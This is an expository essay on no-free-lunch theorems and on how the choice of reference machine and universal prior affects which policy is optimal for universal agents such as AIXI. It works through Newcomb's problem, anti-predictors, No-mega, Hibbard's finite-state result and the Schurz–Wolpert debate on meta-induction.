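# No-free-lunch results and reference-machine dependence in the optimality of universal agents

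## What is the anti-predictor worry, and in what setting can it be tested?

No-free-lunch theorems in the mathematics of learning, search and decision show that all procedures perform equally well on average over all the problems in some class, given a specified way of averaging. Related results concern universal agents, idealised decision-makers meant to do well in any environment a computer program could describe. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is optimal only relative to a prior, an assignment of weights to environments before any evidence comes in. The usual prior depends on an arbitrary choice of computer, called the reference machine. Changing the machine can make a different policy optimal, sometimes an absurd one.

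Both bodies of work bear on the philosophical question of whether one way of making decisions is better than its rivals in general or only in certain environments. Philosophers compare decision procedures (general methods, such as causal or evidential decision theory, that yield a choice from a problem and a prior) largely by testing them on puzzle cases. Many of these puzzles involve a predictor who rewards people for being disposed to decide in a particular way. The anti-predictor worry is that for every such predictor, one can imagine another who punishes the same disposition. Which procedure does best would then depend on how likely each predictor is.

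### Newcomb's problem and its mirror image

Newcomb's problem is the standard puzzle of this kind. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already worked out which the player will choose, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw one-boxing.

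If the predictor never errs, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. But by the time of the choice, the $1,000,000 is either already in the opaque box or not, and the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) say that game theory seems to give two conflicting recommendations here. They trace the conflict to different assumptions about how the player's choice and the prediction depend on each other. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good they expect the world to be given that they perform it, so they one-box. Causal decision theorists hold fixed whatever the act cannot influence, so they two-box.

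An anti-predictor is just as reliable as the ordinary predictor, but it puts the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw *two*-boxing. It therefore rewards the disposition to two-box and punishes the disposition to one-box, the reverse of the ordinary predictor. With perfect prediction, the winnings are as follows.

| Disposition | Ordinary predictor | Anti-predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
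| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

A player who knows which predictor is at work has no great difficulty. An evidential decision theorist who knows that she faces the anti-predictor will take both boxes, as will a causal one. The trouble starts when the player does not know. Let p be the probability that the predictor is the ordinary one. A one-boxing disposition then earns 1,000,000p dollars on average, and a two-boxing disposition earns

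1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff only when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. At p = 0.5 the effects of the two predictors cancel, so each disposition has an even chance at the million, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more because it also takes the transparent box.

Perfect prediction is not essential to this. Suppose that either predictor is right with probability q. One-boxing then leads when

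(2p − 1)(2q − 1) > 0.001,

where 0.001 is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With q = 0.9 the threshold for p rises only to about 0.5006. The two probabilities play the same part in the formula because an anti-predictor who is always right fills the box exactly as an ordinary predictor who is always wrong would. Doubt about what sort of predictor one faces has the same effect as doubt about its competence.

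All these figures are average winnings for a player already disposed to one-box or two-box, when the predictor responds to that disposition. Causal decision theorists evaluate acts rather than dispositions. At the moment of choice, the opaque box contains an amount X that the player cannot change. One-boxing yields X and two-boxing yields X + $1,000, whichever predictor filled the box. By this measure, two-boxing is better by $1,000 at every value of p, with or without an anti-predictor.

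The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz emphasises this difference in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Functional decision theory tells an agent to consider what would happen if the theory itself recommended one act or another, and it favours one-boxing even in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Schwarz objects that a player does better by taking both boxes, whether they can see a million in the right-hand box or can see that it is empty. He grants that one may also compare whole lifetimes, as an engineer would when deciding what sort of agent to build, and that this comparison can favour the one-boxer, but he finds no guarantee that it will. Someone might be set on punishing users of functional decision theory, offering them only bad and worse options while offering users of causal decision theory very good ones. An engineer who expected such a person would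 be wise to build a different agent. The worry therefore extends beyond Newcomb's problem to any setting where one scores dispositions and the environment can respond to them.

### Where the worry came from

The case for scoring dispositions draws heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory. His *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) argued that an AI with access to its own source code would turn itself from a two-boxer into a one-boxer if it considered in advance that it might face the problem. It also argued that an agent expecting Newcomb-like problems, without knowing their exact form, would have to give itself a disposition that generally earns high rewards on such problems. The mirror image casts doubt on whether a disposition can generally do so. If the problems an agent might face include the mirror image of each Newcomb problem, with equal weight,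 the two dispositions earn the same apart from the spare $1,000.

Commenters on Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, stated the objection more sharply. The post describes an honest and perfectly reliable predictor called Omega, who tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks for $100. On heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being disposed to pay is worth −100 × 0.5 + 10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950 on average, and being disposed to refuse is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100.

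One commenter answered with "No-mega", who is as trustworthy as Omega and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega, but nothing to anyone who would have paid. No-mega does this without asking anything or offering a choice. The commenter then imagined a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega with probability 1 − p, and asked what one should commit to before opening it. With Nesov's figures, being disposed to pay Omega earns an average of $4,950(1 − p), and being disposed to refuse earns $10,000p, so paying is better when p is below 99/299, or about 0.33. (A reply in the thread got 9/29 by treating the payment as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) The threshold is well below one half because Omega rewards payers only on heads, while No-mega rewards refusers every time.

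No-mega is a harder opponent than the mirror-image anti-predictor. In the mirror-image case, a player who knows which one is present can one-box with the predictor and two-box with the anti-predictor. Knowing this doesn't help with No-mega, because the reward depends on what the player would have done in a different situation. The odds that count are those from before the player meets Omega or No-mega, since both respond to a disposition the player already had. Some commenters argued instead that once Omega has really appeared, its probability is about 1 and No-mega can be ignored, which would be right if the decision began at that moment. Another commenter felt that No-mega was somehow cheating, but couldn't say how it differed from Omega in that respect.

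The argument came up again in a LessWrong discussion in June 2010. The opening comment said that anyone who intends today to pay Omega will certainly lose if No-mega turns up, and vice versa, and that nobody knows which is more common in our universe. The commenter noticed that the same objection applies to Newcomb's problem. Nesov replied that thought experiments come with stated conditions, including the absence of relevant No-megas. This is a fair defence of the puzzle, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what disposition to have in a world without stated conditions.

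A more ambitious reply in the same discussion appealed to symmetry. For any being that does X if it predicts that you would pay Omega and Y if it predicts that you would refuse, there is a dual being that does the reverse. The proponent held that a being and its dual are about equally likely under the universal prior (a weighting of possibilities by the length of their descriptions, which needs a proper definition). All such beings together would then give no reason to favour either disposition. The proponent made an exception for Omega, because Omega's dual would pretend to be Omega, and the story stipulates that Omega is honest.

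Another participant raised the obvious difficulty that if honesty can tilt the weights in favour of Omega, it can presumably tilt them in other pairs too, and then the cancellation no longer holds in general. The proponent tried a second definition of "dual" to deal with this, but had already admitted a deeper unease about being unable to prove that these tiny probabilities would not dominate everything once the symmetry broke, especially with high stakes. That unease was justified, because "about equally likely" is a claim about a weighting, and making it requires defining the class of possibilities and the weights on them, both of which work on universal agents supplies.

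### Environments, policies and value

The setting is that of general reinforcement learning, in the form that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give it. An agent and its surroundings take turns. At step t the agent chooses an action aₜ from a finite set and receives a percept eₜ, which is an observation oₜ together with a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The record of everything before step t,

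a₁e₁ a₂e₂ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁,

is the history. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. An environment, written ν, is a rule, possibly random, that returns an observation and a reward after each action, given the history so far. Formally, it gives the probability of each sequence of percepts for each sequence of actions, on the condition that present percepts do not depend on actions still to come.

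Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the idea with a coin game. In each round the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the coins as they land are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the chances of zero, one and two heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the policy "always guess one" wins half the time and no policy does better. Coins that each land heads nine times in ten make a different environment, in which guessing two wins 81 per cent of rounds and guessing one wins 18 per cent. Which of these two fixed policies is better therefore depends on the environment. A more elaborate policy could count past results and switch its guess when the coins looked biased.

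To compare policies over time one needs to trade early rewards against late ones. A discount function does this by giving step t an importance γₜ, with a finite total Γ = γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …. The value of policy π in environment ν is then

V(π, ν) = (1/Γ) · E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …].

This formula weights each reward by the importance of its step, adds up the weighted rewards, averages over any chance in the environment, and divides by Γ so that the result lies between 0 and 1. A common choice is γₜ = γᵗ for some fixed γ below 1. Legg and Hutter calculate that with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts for about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps away for just over 0.004. An agent with this discount hardly plans beyond 20 steps.

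The choice of discount can by itself reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, and another that spends 80 steps exploring at an average of 0.2 and earns 1.0 from then on. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36, but after 1,000 steps the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Under the discount γᵗ the explorer's value is 0.2 + 0.8γ⁸⁰. This is roughly 0.21 at γ = 0.95, and it exceeds 0.9 only when γ is above about 0.998. Legg and Hutter did not want their measure to depend on the choice of γ, so they left discounting out and admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Leike and Hutter fix one discount function, so in their results changes in the ranking come only from the weights on environments.

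Both versions of Newcomb's problem fit into this framework, though imperfectly. Let the agent act once, and divide the winnings by $1,001,000 to bring them between 0 and 1. The ordinary problem becomes an environment N that returns a reward of about 0.999 for one-boxing and 0.001 for two-boxing. The mirror image becomes an environment N′ that returns 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. This translation keeps the payoffs, but N doesn't record that the box was already full or empty before the choice, so it leaves out the causal decision theorist's reason for two-boxing. The framework also assigns value to policies, which are complete descriptions of an agent's dispositions, so it doesn't represent the view that only acts should be evaluated.

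The results about universal agents do not directly apply to No-mega. They cover environments that respond to the actions in the actual history, whereas No-mega rewards the agent according to what its policy prescribes for a history that never took place. The same limit applies to any other environment that reads policies.

### Weights from program length

The next step is to combine a policy's values in many environments into one number. Some environments must count for more than others, because the class is infinite and no uniform distribution over it exists. This differs from the no-free-lunch theorems, which start roughly by giving every environment the same weight. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. For example, nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³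 + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58.

To turn the razor into arithmetic one needs a measure of simplicity, and program length provides it. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, including a program that simulates another computer. Fix one such machine U and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on U:

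K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it with a loop. A long string of coin-toss results almost always has high complexity, since there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

K depends on U, but only to a limited extent. For any other universal machine U′, some program q makes U′ simulate U, so whatever U can produce from a program p, U′ can produce from q followed by p. Complexity measured on U′ is therefore at most complexity measured on U plus the length of q, which is the same for every object x. The same reasoning holds in the other direction, so changing the reference machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. This result is called the invariance theorem. Legg and Hutter took the constant to be small for reasonable machines and regarded K as nearly independent of the choice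 of machine.

Environments get a complexity by way of a list. The class that Leike and Hutter use contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, to any accuracy, though perhaps without its ever being clear how close the approximation has come. (Legg and Hutter used the narrower class in which a program can compute the probabilities outright.) One can number all these environments, and K(ν) is the complexity of ν's number. The weight of an environment is

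w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

so each further bit in the shortest description halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to specify gets about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20. Programs on the reference machine are such that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

These weights are one example of a universal prior. Leike and Hutter define the term more broadly, as any assignment of positive weight to every environment in the class, with total weight at most 1. Such a prior is universal in the sense that it excludes no environment in the class. The definition places no other limit on how the weight is spread, and the negative results about AIXI rely on that freedom.

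From a universal prior one obtains the universal mixture, written ξ, which is the weighted average of all the environments:

ξ(percepts given actions) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts given actions), summed over every ν in the class.

One can treat ξ as the single environment an agent should expect if it knows only that its surroundings belong to the class and gives each candidate its prior weight. As percepts come in, Bayesian updating shifts weight toward the environments that made them more probable. A second construction feeds the reference machine random bits as its program and uses the probability that the machine outputs each sequence of percepts. The two constructions are equivalent for the theory's purposes, though they may not assign exactly the same probabilities.

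AIXI is the policy with the highest value in a universal mixture:

AIXI = the π that maximises V(π, ξ).

Each mixture has its own AIXI, and ties between best actions can be broken in any way. Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that one could calculate the best policy if one knew the true environment. Since one does not, AIXI is defined by substituting ξ for the true environment in the same calculation. No computer can carry this out, because K is not computable, and Hutter intended AIXI as a definition of the problem's ideal solution. He called the theory "parameter-free", not counting the reference machine as an adjustable parameter, and argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

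The Legg–Hutter score uses the same ingredients to grade any policy at all. It is the policy's value averaged over the environments in the class with universal-prior weights:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν) = V(π, ξ).

The two expressions on the right are equal because an agent's value in a mixture is the weighted average of its values in the component environments. The score is strictly between 0 and 1, since the class contains one environment that gives reward 1 at every step whatever the agent does, and another that always gives reward 0. AIXI gets the highest score by definition, as long as it uses the same mixture as the score.

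Legg and Hutter checked the score against some intuitions. The chess computer Deep Blue performs very well in one rather complex environment and badly in nearly all others, so it should score very low. A simple learner that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations would beat both Deep Blue and an agent that acts at random. They also considered a case where good reasoning leads to disaster. A questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note after each "yes" and keeping it after each "no". By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying "yes" every time, and on the thirteenth "yes" the questioner shoots the player. A player not clever enough to notice the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter accept that such environments exist and that a clever policy does worse in them. They answer that a test should,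 on average, reward the use of Occam's razor, even if it sometimes fails.

The questioner with the gun resembles the anti-predictor, and the answer to him depends entirely on averaging over environments. The same is true of the calculation with p in Newcomb's problem. It was a small version of a Legg–Hutter score, with only two environments, N with weight p and N′ with weight 1 − p, and the best policy changed when p crossed 0.5005.

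The symmetry argument of June 2010 also left open how the weights of N and N′ compare, and program lengths settle this only up to a constant factor. Adding a short instruction to swap the payoffs turns a program for N into a program for N′, and vice versa. The complexities of the two environments therefore differ by at most some constant c, and neither weight can exceed the other by more than a factor of 2^c. Within that bound, the weights can still be far from equal. Suppose the shortest program for N is one bit shorter than the one for N′. Considering only these two environments, p is then 2/3, and the average winnings are about $666,667 for one-boxing and $334,333 for two-boxing. If the program for N′ is one bit shorter instead, p is 1/3, and two-boxing leads by $667,667 to $333,333. Which program is shorter can depend on the reference machine.

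Dependence on the reference machine is tolerable when the task is only prediction. Ray Solomonoff, who introduced the universal prior in the 1960s, used it to predict sequences of bits. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. A different reference machine changes that bound by a constant, so the predictor may make a few more mistakes before it predicts correctly. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. For instance, a universal prior may put so much weight on permanent punishment for departing from one chosen policy that AIXI never departs from it, and so never learns whether the punishment would happen.

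In this setting, the anti-predictor worry becomes a mathematical question. If π₁ scores higher than π₂ under one universal mixture ξ, does it still score higher under another mixture ξ′ that weights the same environments differently?

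## If all environments count equally, can any procedure do better than another?

The most even-handed way to compare policies is to give every environment the same weight. This can be done for any finite class of environments, and the no-free-lunch theorems describe the consequences. David Wolpert proved the best-known of these theorems for learning from examples. He and William Macready proved similar theorems for search, and Bill Hibbard adapted the idea to agents that act and collect rewards.

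### Learning from examples

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) start *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* with a small example. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only what it was like on the days before. There are eight possible histories. A prediction rule gives one of two answers in each of seven situations (one before the first day, two after it and four after the second), so there are 128 possible rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. If the histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including one that predicts tasty oatmeal will stay tasty and one that predicts the reverse. This is because, whatever has happened so far, half of the histories still possible continue with tasty oatmeal and half with bad.

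*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) deals with supervised learning, where an algorithm sees some labelled cases and must label others. Suppose a bowl of oats is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and that these features determine whether it is tasty. An algorithm has seen six kinds and must classify the other two. Four labellings of those two are consistent with what it has seen. Whichever labelling it picks, it gets both bowls right in one of the four possible worlds, one right in two, and neither right in the fourth. The same reasoning applies to any algorithm and any incomplete set of examples.

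The result depends on scoring only the unseen cases. If the six known bowls also counted, an algorithm that memorised them would beat one that ignored them. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, describes this restriction as a way to separate generalising from remembering, and calls it neither a right nor a wrong way to measure performance.

Even when all environments count equally, whether one procedure can do better than another also depends on how mistakes are scored. Right-or-wrong scoring gives every prediction the same spread of penalties, but graded scoring may not. Suppose that the outcome is 0, ½ or 1, all equally likely, and that the penalty is the distance between prediction and outcome. The average penalty is then ⅓ for guessing ½, and ½ for guessing 0 or 1. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*,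 notes that Wolpert's theorem fails for numerical outcomes of this kind, though a weaker version holds.

Wolpert applies the no-free-lunch theorems to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several algorithms on data held back from training and using whichever did best. He compares it with anti-cross-validation, which uses whichever did worst. Both are rules that turn data into predictions, so they perform equally well under the uniform average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) grants that it is hard to construct problems on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that hardly any scientist would choose it. He takes this preference as evidence that scientists share an assumption about which problems the world contains, though nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

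### Searching for a good point

In the search version, an algorithm looks for a low or high value of an unknown function by evaluating it at one point after another. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, take a finite set X of points and a finite set Y of values, so that there are |Y|^|X| possible functions. An algorithm is a rule that picks the next unvisited point, given the points and values so far. After m evaluations it has a list d of m values. Its performance can be anything that depends only on this list, such as the lowest value found. The theorem is that, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any list d,

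Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every function f.

For algorithms that use no randomness, every list of m values comes from the same number of functions, |Y|^(|X| − m), because each evaluation fixes the value at one point and the unvisited points can still take any value. Suppose three boxes, A, B and C, may each hold a prize. One searcher opens A and then B. Another opens A, then B if A held a prize or C if it did not. Each searcher finds at least one prize in six of the eight possible arrangements. By the same reasoning, when all functions count equally, an algorithm that moves toward higher values is no better at finding a maximum than one that moves toward lower values.

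Many practical algorithms revisit points they have already evaluated. Wolpert and Macready's search theorem counts only distinct evaluations, so a revisit earns no credit and the algorithm in effect gets another try. This is reasonable when the aim is to find a good point. It is a more serious restriction for an agent that collects a reward every time it acts, because such an agent benefits from repeating a good option once it has found one.

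Wolpert and Macready also describe performance under any weighting of the functions, uniform or not. The probability that algorithm a achieves performance φ is

Σ P(f) · D(f, a), summed over every f,

where D(f, a) is the probability that a achieves φ on f. The weights P(f) describe only the world, and the numbers D(f, a) describe only how the algorithm does on each function. An algorithm does well when the two are aligned, that is, when it performs well on the functions that carry most of the weight. The Legg–Hutter score, Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), has the same form.

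### Agents in environments that never repeat

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, asked what the theorem implies for that score. (The paper also proves that a specially built reference machine can tie the score closely to performance in a single environment.) Hibbard replaced the infinite class of environments with finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states. In each state, every action leads to a definite next state, observation and reward. Machines with the same number of states get equal weight. An agent's score is its average reward over a limited number of steps, averaged again over the machines.

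Equal weights alone don't make all agents equal here, since an agent that returns to a state can use what it learned there. Hibbard therefore allowed only machines that can never be in the same state twice and that have enough states to last until the end of the test. This restriction serves the same purpose as the ban on revisiting in search. He proved that under this condition every agent's score is exactly the mean of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a clever learner, a random agent and an agent that always repeats one action all score ½.

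The proof considers one reward at a time. For any state s and action a, the machines fall into groups according to the reward they give for a in s. Changing only that reward from r₁ to r₂ turns a machine in the r₁ group into one in the r₂ group. The new machine is also in the class, because rewards don't affect which state comes next. Changing the reward back recovers the original machine, so the machines in the two groups pair off one to one.

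When the same agent runs in both partner machines, it cannot have observed the differing reward before it acts in state s, because s comes up at most once. Its history up to that point is the same in both machines, or has the same probabilities if the agent acts at random. It is therefore equally likely in each machine to reach s at step i and take action a. The different reward may change how the agent behaves afterwards, but this affects only later states and actions, which have their own pairings.

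Let Q(i, s, a) be the sum, over one pile, of the probabilities that the agent takes a in s at step i. The pairing shows that Q is the same for every pile. When we add over all states and actions, each possible reward therefore has the same total weight at step i, so the agent's average reward at that step is the unweighted mean of the possible rewards. This is true at every step, so the score is also that mean, regardless of how early and late steps are weighted.

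Hibbard's pairing makes the anti-predictor idea exact. The defender of symmetry in the June 2010 discussion had to assume that a being and its dual were about equally likely, but in Hibbard's class a machine and its partner have exactly equal weights, and no agent can tell them apart in time to benefit.

Partners differ in only one reward, so it takes two changes to get from Newcomb's problem to its mirror image, which reverses two rewards. If we leave out the $1,000 and count the million as 1, the ordinary predictor gives 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. Changing the first reward to 0 gives a predictor who never fills the box, and then changing the second to 1 gives the anti-predictor. The full set also includes a predictor who always fills the box. In an equal mixture of all four, each act wins the million half the time.

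With the $1,000 restored, the result of an equal weighting depends on the class of environments. In the equal mixture of N and N′ alone, two-boxing was worth $501,000 and one-boxing $500,000. In a class like Hibbard's, either act can pay $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, which makes 16 reward tables, and both acts average $500,500. The extra $1,000 for two-boxing disappears because the larger class includes environments where one-boxers receive $1,001,000, and excluding those environments is a substantive assumption about the world.

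### A worked example with two steps

Suppose an agent chooses twice between actions a and b, earning 0 or 1 each time. In the version without repetition, the agent starts in one state, and its first action determines which of two other states it moves to. There are three states with two actions each, so an environment is a table of six rewards, and there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tables. Any policy collects two of the six rewards, one at each step. Its total is 0 in 16 tables, 1 in 32 and 2 in 16, for an average of 1. This holds even if the policy bases its second action on its first reward.

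If the same state comes up both times, the table has only two rewards, one for a and one for b, so there are four possible tables. The totals below are for an agent that starts with a.

| Rewards for a and b | Stay after a reward, switch after none | Always stay | Always switch | Switch after a reward, stay after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
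| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The rules no longer tie, even though the four tables count equally. A reward for a at the first step guarantees another for a at the second, and a zero guarantees another zero. An agent that repeats a after a reward and switches after a zero therefore gains a quarter of a point on average, while one that does the opposite loses a quarter. In the 64-table case, the rules tie under the uniform average because the first reward carries no information about the second.

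Among rules that begin with a, staying after a reward and switching after none does at least as well as the others in all four tables, so its average reward is at least as high however the tables are weighted. It isn't the best policy in every table, though. When a gives 0 and b gives 1, an agent that chose b both times would earn 2, while this rule earns 1.

The four tables are among the 64, as the cases where both second-step states repeat the rewards of the first step. The sensible rule collects 5 over those four. Since every policy collects 64 over the whole set, the sensible rule collects 59 over the remaining 60 tables, an average of slightly less than 1. The perverse rule collects 3 over the four tables and 61 over the rest. It makes up the shortfall partly in tables where a and b exchange their rewards after the first step. There are four such tables (counting those where the two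 rewards are equal and the exchange makes no difference), and over them the perverse rule averages 1.25 and the sensible rule 0.75.

The tie does not require uniform weights. Wolpert and Macready point out that it holds under any weighting that draws each value independently from the same distribution. For example, if each of the six rewards is 1 with probability 0.9, every policy in the 64-table case averages 1.8. The tie also holds when a fixed set of values is shuffled among the points. If exactly one of three boxes holds a prize, finding the first box empty raises the chance for each of the others from ⅓ to ½. The past therefore carries some information, but it gives no reason to prefer one unopened box to the other, and every order of opening finds the prize within two tries in two cases out of three. The tie can be broken only if the past helps to show which of the available options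 is better.

Hibbard argues that the second law of thermodynamics prevents the physical universe from ever returning to the same state, but that people learn without exact repetition by noticing that new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure of intelligence has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. Wolpert and Macready found a related exception for functions that change during a search. Averaged over all the ways a function could change, algorithms perform equally well on every value after the first. But if the function shifts one place at each step, only a searcher that shifts with it sees the same value every time.

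### Why average uniformly?

In his 2020 paper, Wolpert treats the uniform distribution over all possible functions as a tool for proving things about other distributions. He doesn't ask readers to believe that the world is a random draw from it, and few people do. The main lesson he draws is that whatever an algorithm gains on one set of problems, it loses on the rest. Wolpert and Macready likewise take it as certain that practitioners face problems with some structure, but they argue that the existence of structure alone doesn't favour any algorithm. Someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. Similarly, a player who learns only that the ordinary predictor and the anti-predictor are not equally common still doesn't know which disposition to have.

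Wolpert supports this with a second theorem, which averages over priors instead of functions. If one algorithm beats another under some set of priors, it must lose correspondingly over the rest. By symmetry, every function has the same average weight across all possible priors, so averaging uniformly over priors is equivalent to averaging uniformly over functions. Wolpert and Macready infer that the uniform prior is typical in how it ranks algorithms.

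Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this inconclusive, because the new theorem requires equal weights on priors just as the old one required equal weights on functions. Schurz makes the same objection with a calculation. If p is the probability of one of two outcomes, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then the average of p is ∫ p dp = ½, the same probability the uniform prior assigns. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, a player who is completely uncertain about the share p of ordinary predictors has the same expected winnings as one who is certain that p is one half.

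Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to the uniform distribution. Following a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, they observe that under this distribution the next label is a fifty-fifty guess no matter how many examples one has seen. Using it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all learners perform equally well. Wolpert had argued that anyone who favours an algorithm must show that the true prior suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert is the one who needs to justify a prior. Ignorance supports the claim that the algorithms *might* all be equally good, but not the much stronger claim that they are.

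They also question what a probability distribution over problems would describe. If it describes someone's degrees of belief, then the uniform distribution needs a defence like any other, and they report that philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that ignorance requires it. If it describes physical chances, then someone has to say what process generates the problems and why it makes each one equally likely.

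The meaning of "equally" also depends on what one counts. In the oatmeal example, one could give the same weight to each possible number of tasty days instead of to each history. Zero, one, two and three tasty days then have a probability of ¼ each. The only history with three tasty days has probability ¼, while the three histories with two tasty days have probability 1/12 each. After two tasty days, the chance of a third is now ¼ ÷ (¼ + 1/12) = ¾, so a predictor who expects the pattern to continue has an advantage. Similarly, different machines in Hibbard's model can behave identically, so giving each machine the same weight gives more weight to behaviours that many machines produce.

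Wolpert is right that gains and losses cancel when all environments are counted equally, and this result requires no belief about the world. But it justifies indifference between procedures only if there are grounds for treating the environments as equally likely, and on this point his critics have the better argument. Their argument does not supply another prior, however. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes the outcome as a theory that calls for a non-uniform prior but leaves human designers to choose it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, propose favouring simple hypotheses, but Wolpert regards this as another assumption about the prior, fully consistent with his theorems.

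Sterkenburg and Grünwald do accept a weaker result that needs no weights. For any algorithm that maps data directly to conclusions, there is a situation where it does badly and some other algorithm does well. This rules out a universal algorithm but still allows one algorithm to be better than another. They cite work by Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences, where for every method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more, so no method is best.

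The weaker result also applies only to rules whose sole input is data. Many standard learning algorithms need a model as well, meaning a set of hypotheses that the user considers worth fitting, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that one can justify such an algorithm relative to the model it receives. A policy is a data-only rule, since it maps a history to an action. Causal and evidential decision theory are more like the algorithms that need a model, since they can't recommend an action without a prior.

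### Schurz and Wolpert on meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, believes that one method of prediction deserves preference whatever the prior. In his 2019 book *Hume's Problem Solved*, he defends meta-induction, which uses the track records of other prediction methods. The meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of the available methods' predictions, giving more weight to methods that have outperformed the meta-inductivist so far. For every possible sequence of events, this is at least as successful in the long run as the best available method.

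The averaging is important. Schurz warns that a cruder meta-inductivist, which copies whichever method is in the lead, is not always optimal. Suppose one method is right only on even days, a second is right only on odd days, and the copier follows the first when they are tied. On day one the copier follows the first method and is wrong. The second method now leads, so the copier follows it on day two and is wrong again. The methods are then tied, and the pattern repeats. The copier is never right, although each method is right half the time.

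Meta-induction never does worse than other methods in the long run, and sometimes does better. Schurz reconciles this with the no-free-lunch theorem by noting that a uniform distribution over infinite sequences gives a total probability of zero to those where meta-induction has the advantage. Under that distribution, events are like tosses of a fair coin, and all methods do equally badly on almost every sequence. There are uncountably many exceptions, and they are the only worlds where intelligent prediction could succeed, so Schurz thinks it unreasonable to rule them out in advance.

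Wolpert accepts the guarantee as a free lunch, but of a different kind. His theorems compare methods by their average scores, not problem by problem. For example, method B could score 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 on eleven problems, while method A scores 10 where B scores 0 and one point less than B on the rest. Both methods get each score from 0 to 10 once, so their averages, best results and worst results are the same. But A never loses by more than one point and once wins by ten. Wolpert attributes meta-induction's advantage to lopsided comparisons like this one, and adds that conventional Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method because of them.

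He also denies that meta-induction succeeds whenever any method does. Suppose the choice is between a majority rule, which predicts whatever has been more common, and an anti-majority rule, which predicts the opposite. If the function is constant, cross-validation picks the majority rule and is always right, while anti-cross-validation is always wrong. Since the two must tie on average over all functions, anti-cross-validation must do better than guessing, and cross-validation worse, under some other prior.

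Schurz agrees, but replies that the sensible method here has no access to the perverse method's predictions. If it did, it would detect the perverse method's success and converge to it. His theorem covers only methods that the meta-inductivist can consult. He also concedes that meta-induction does slightly worse in the short run, while it learns which methods to follow.

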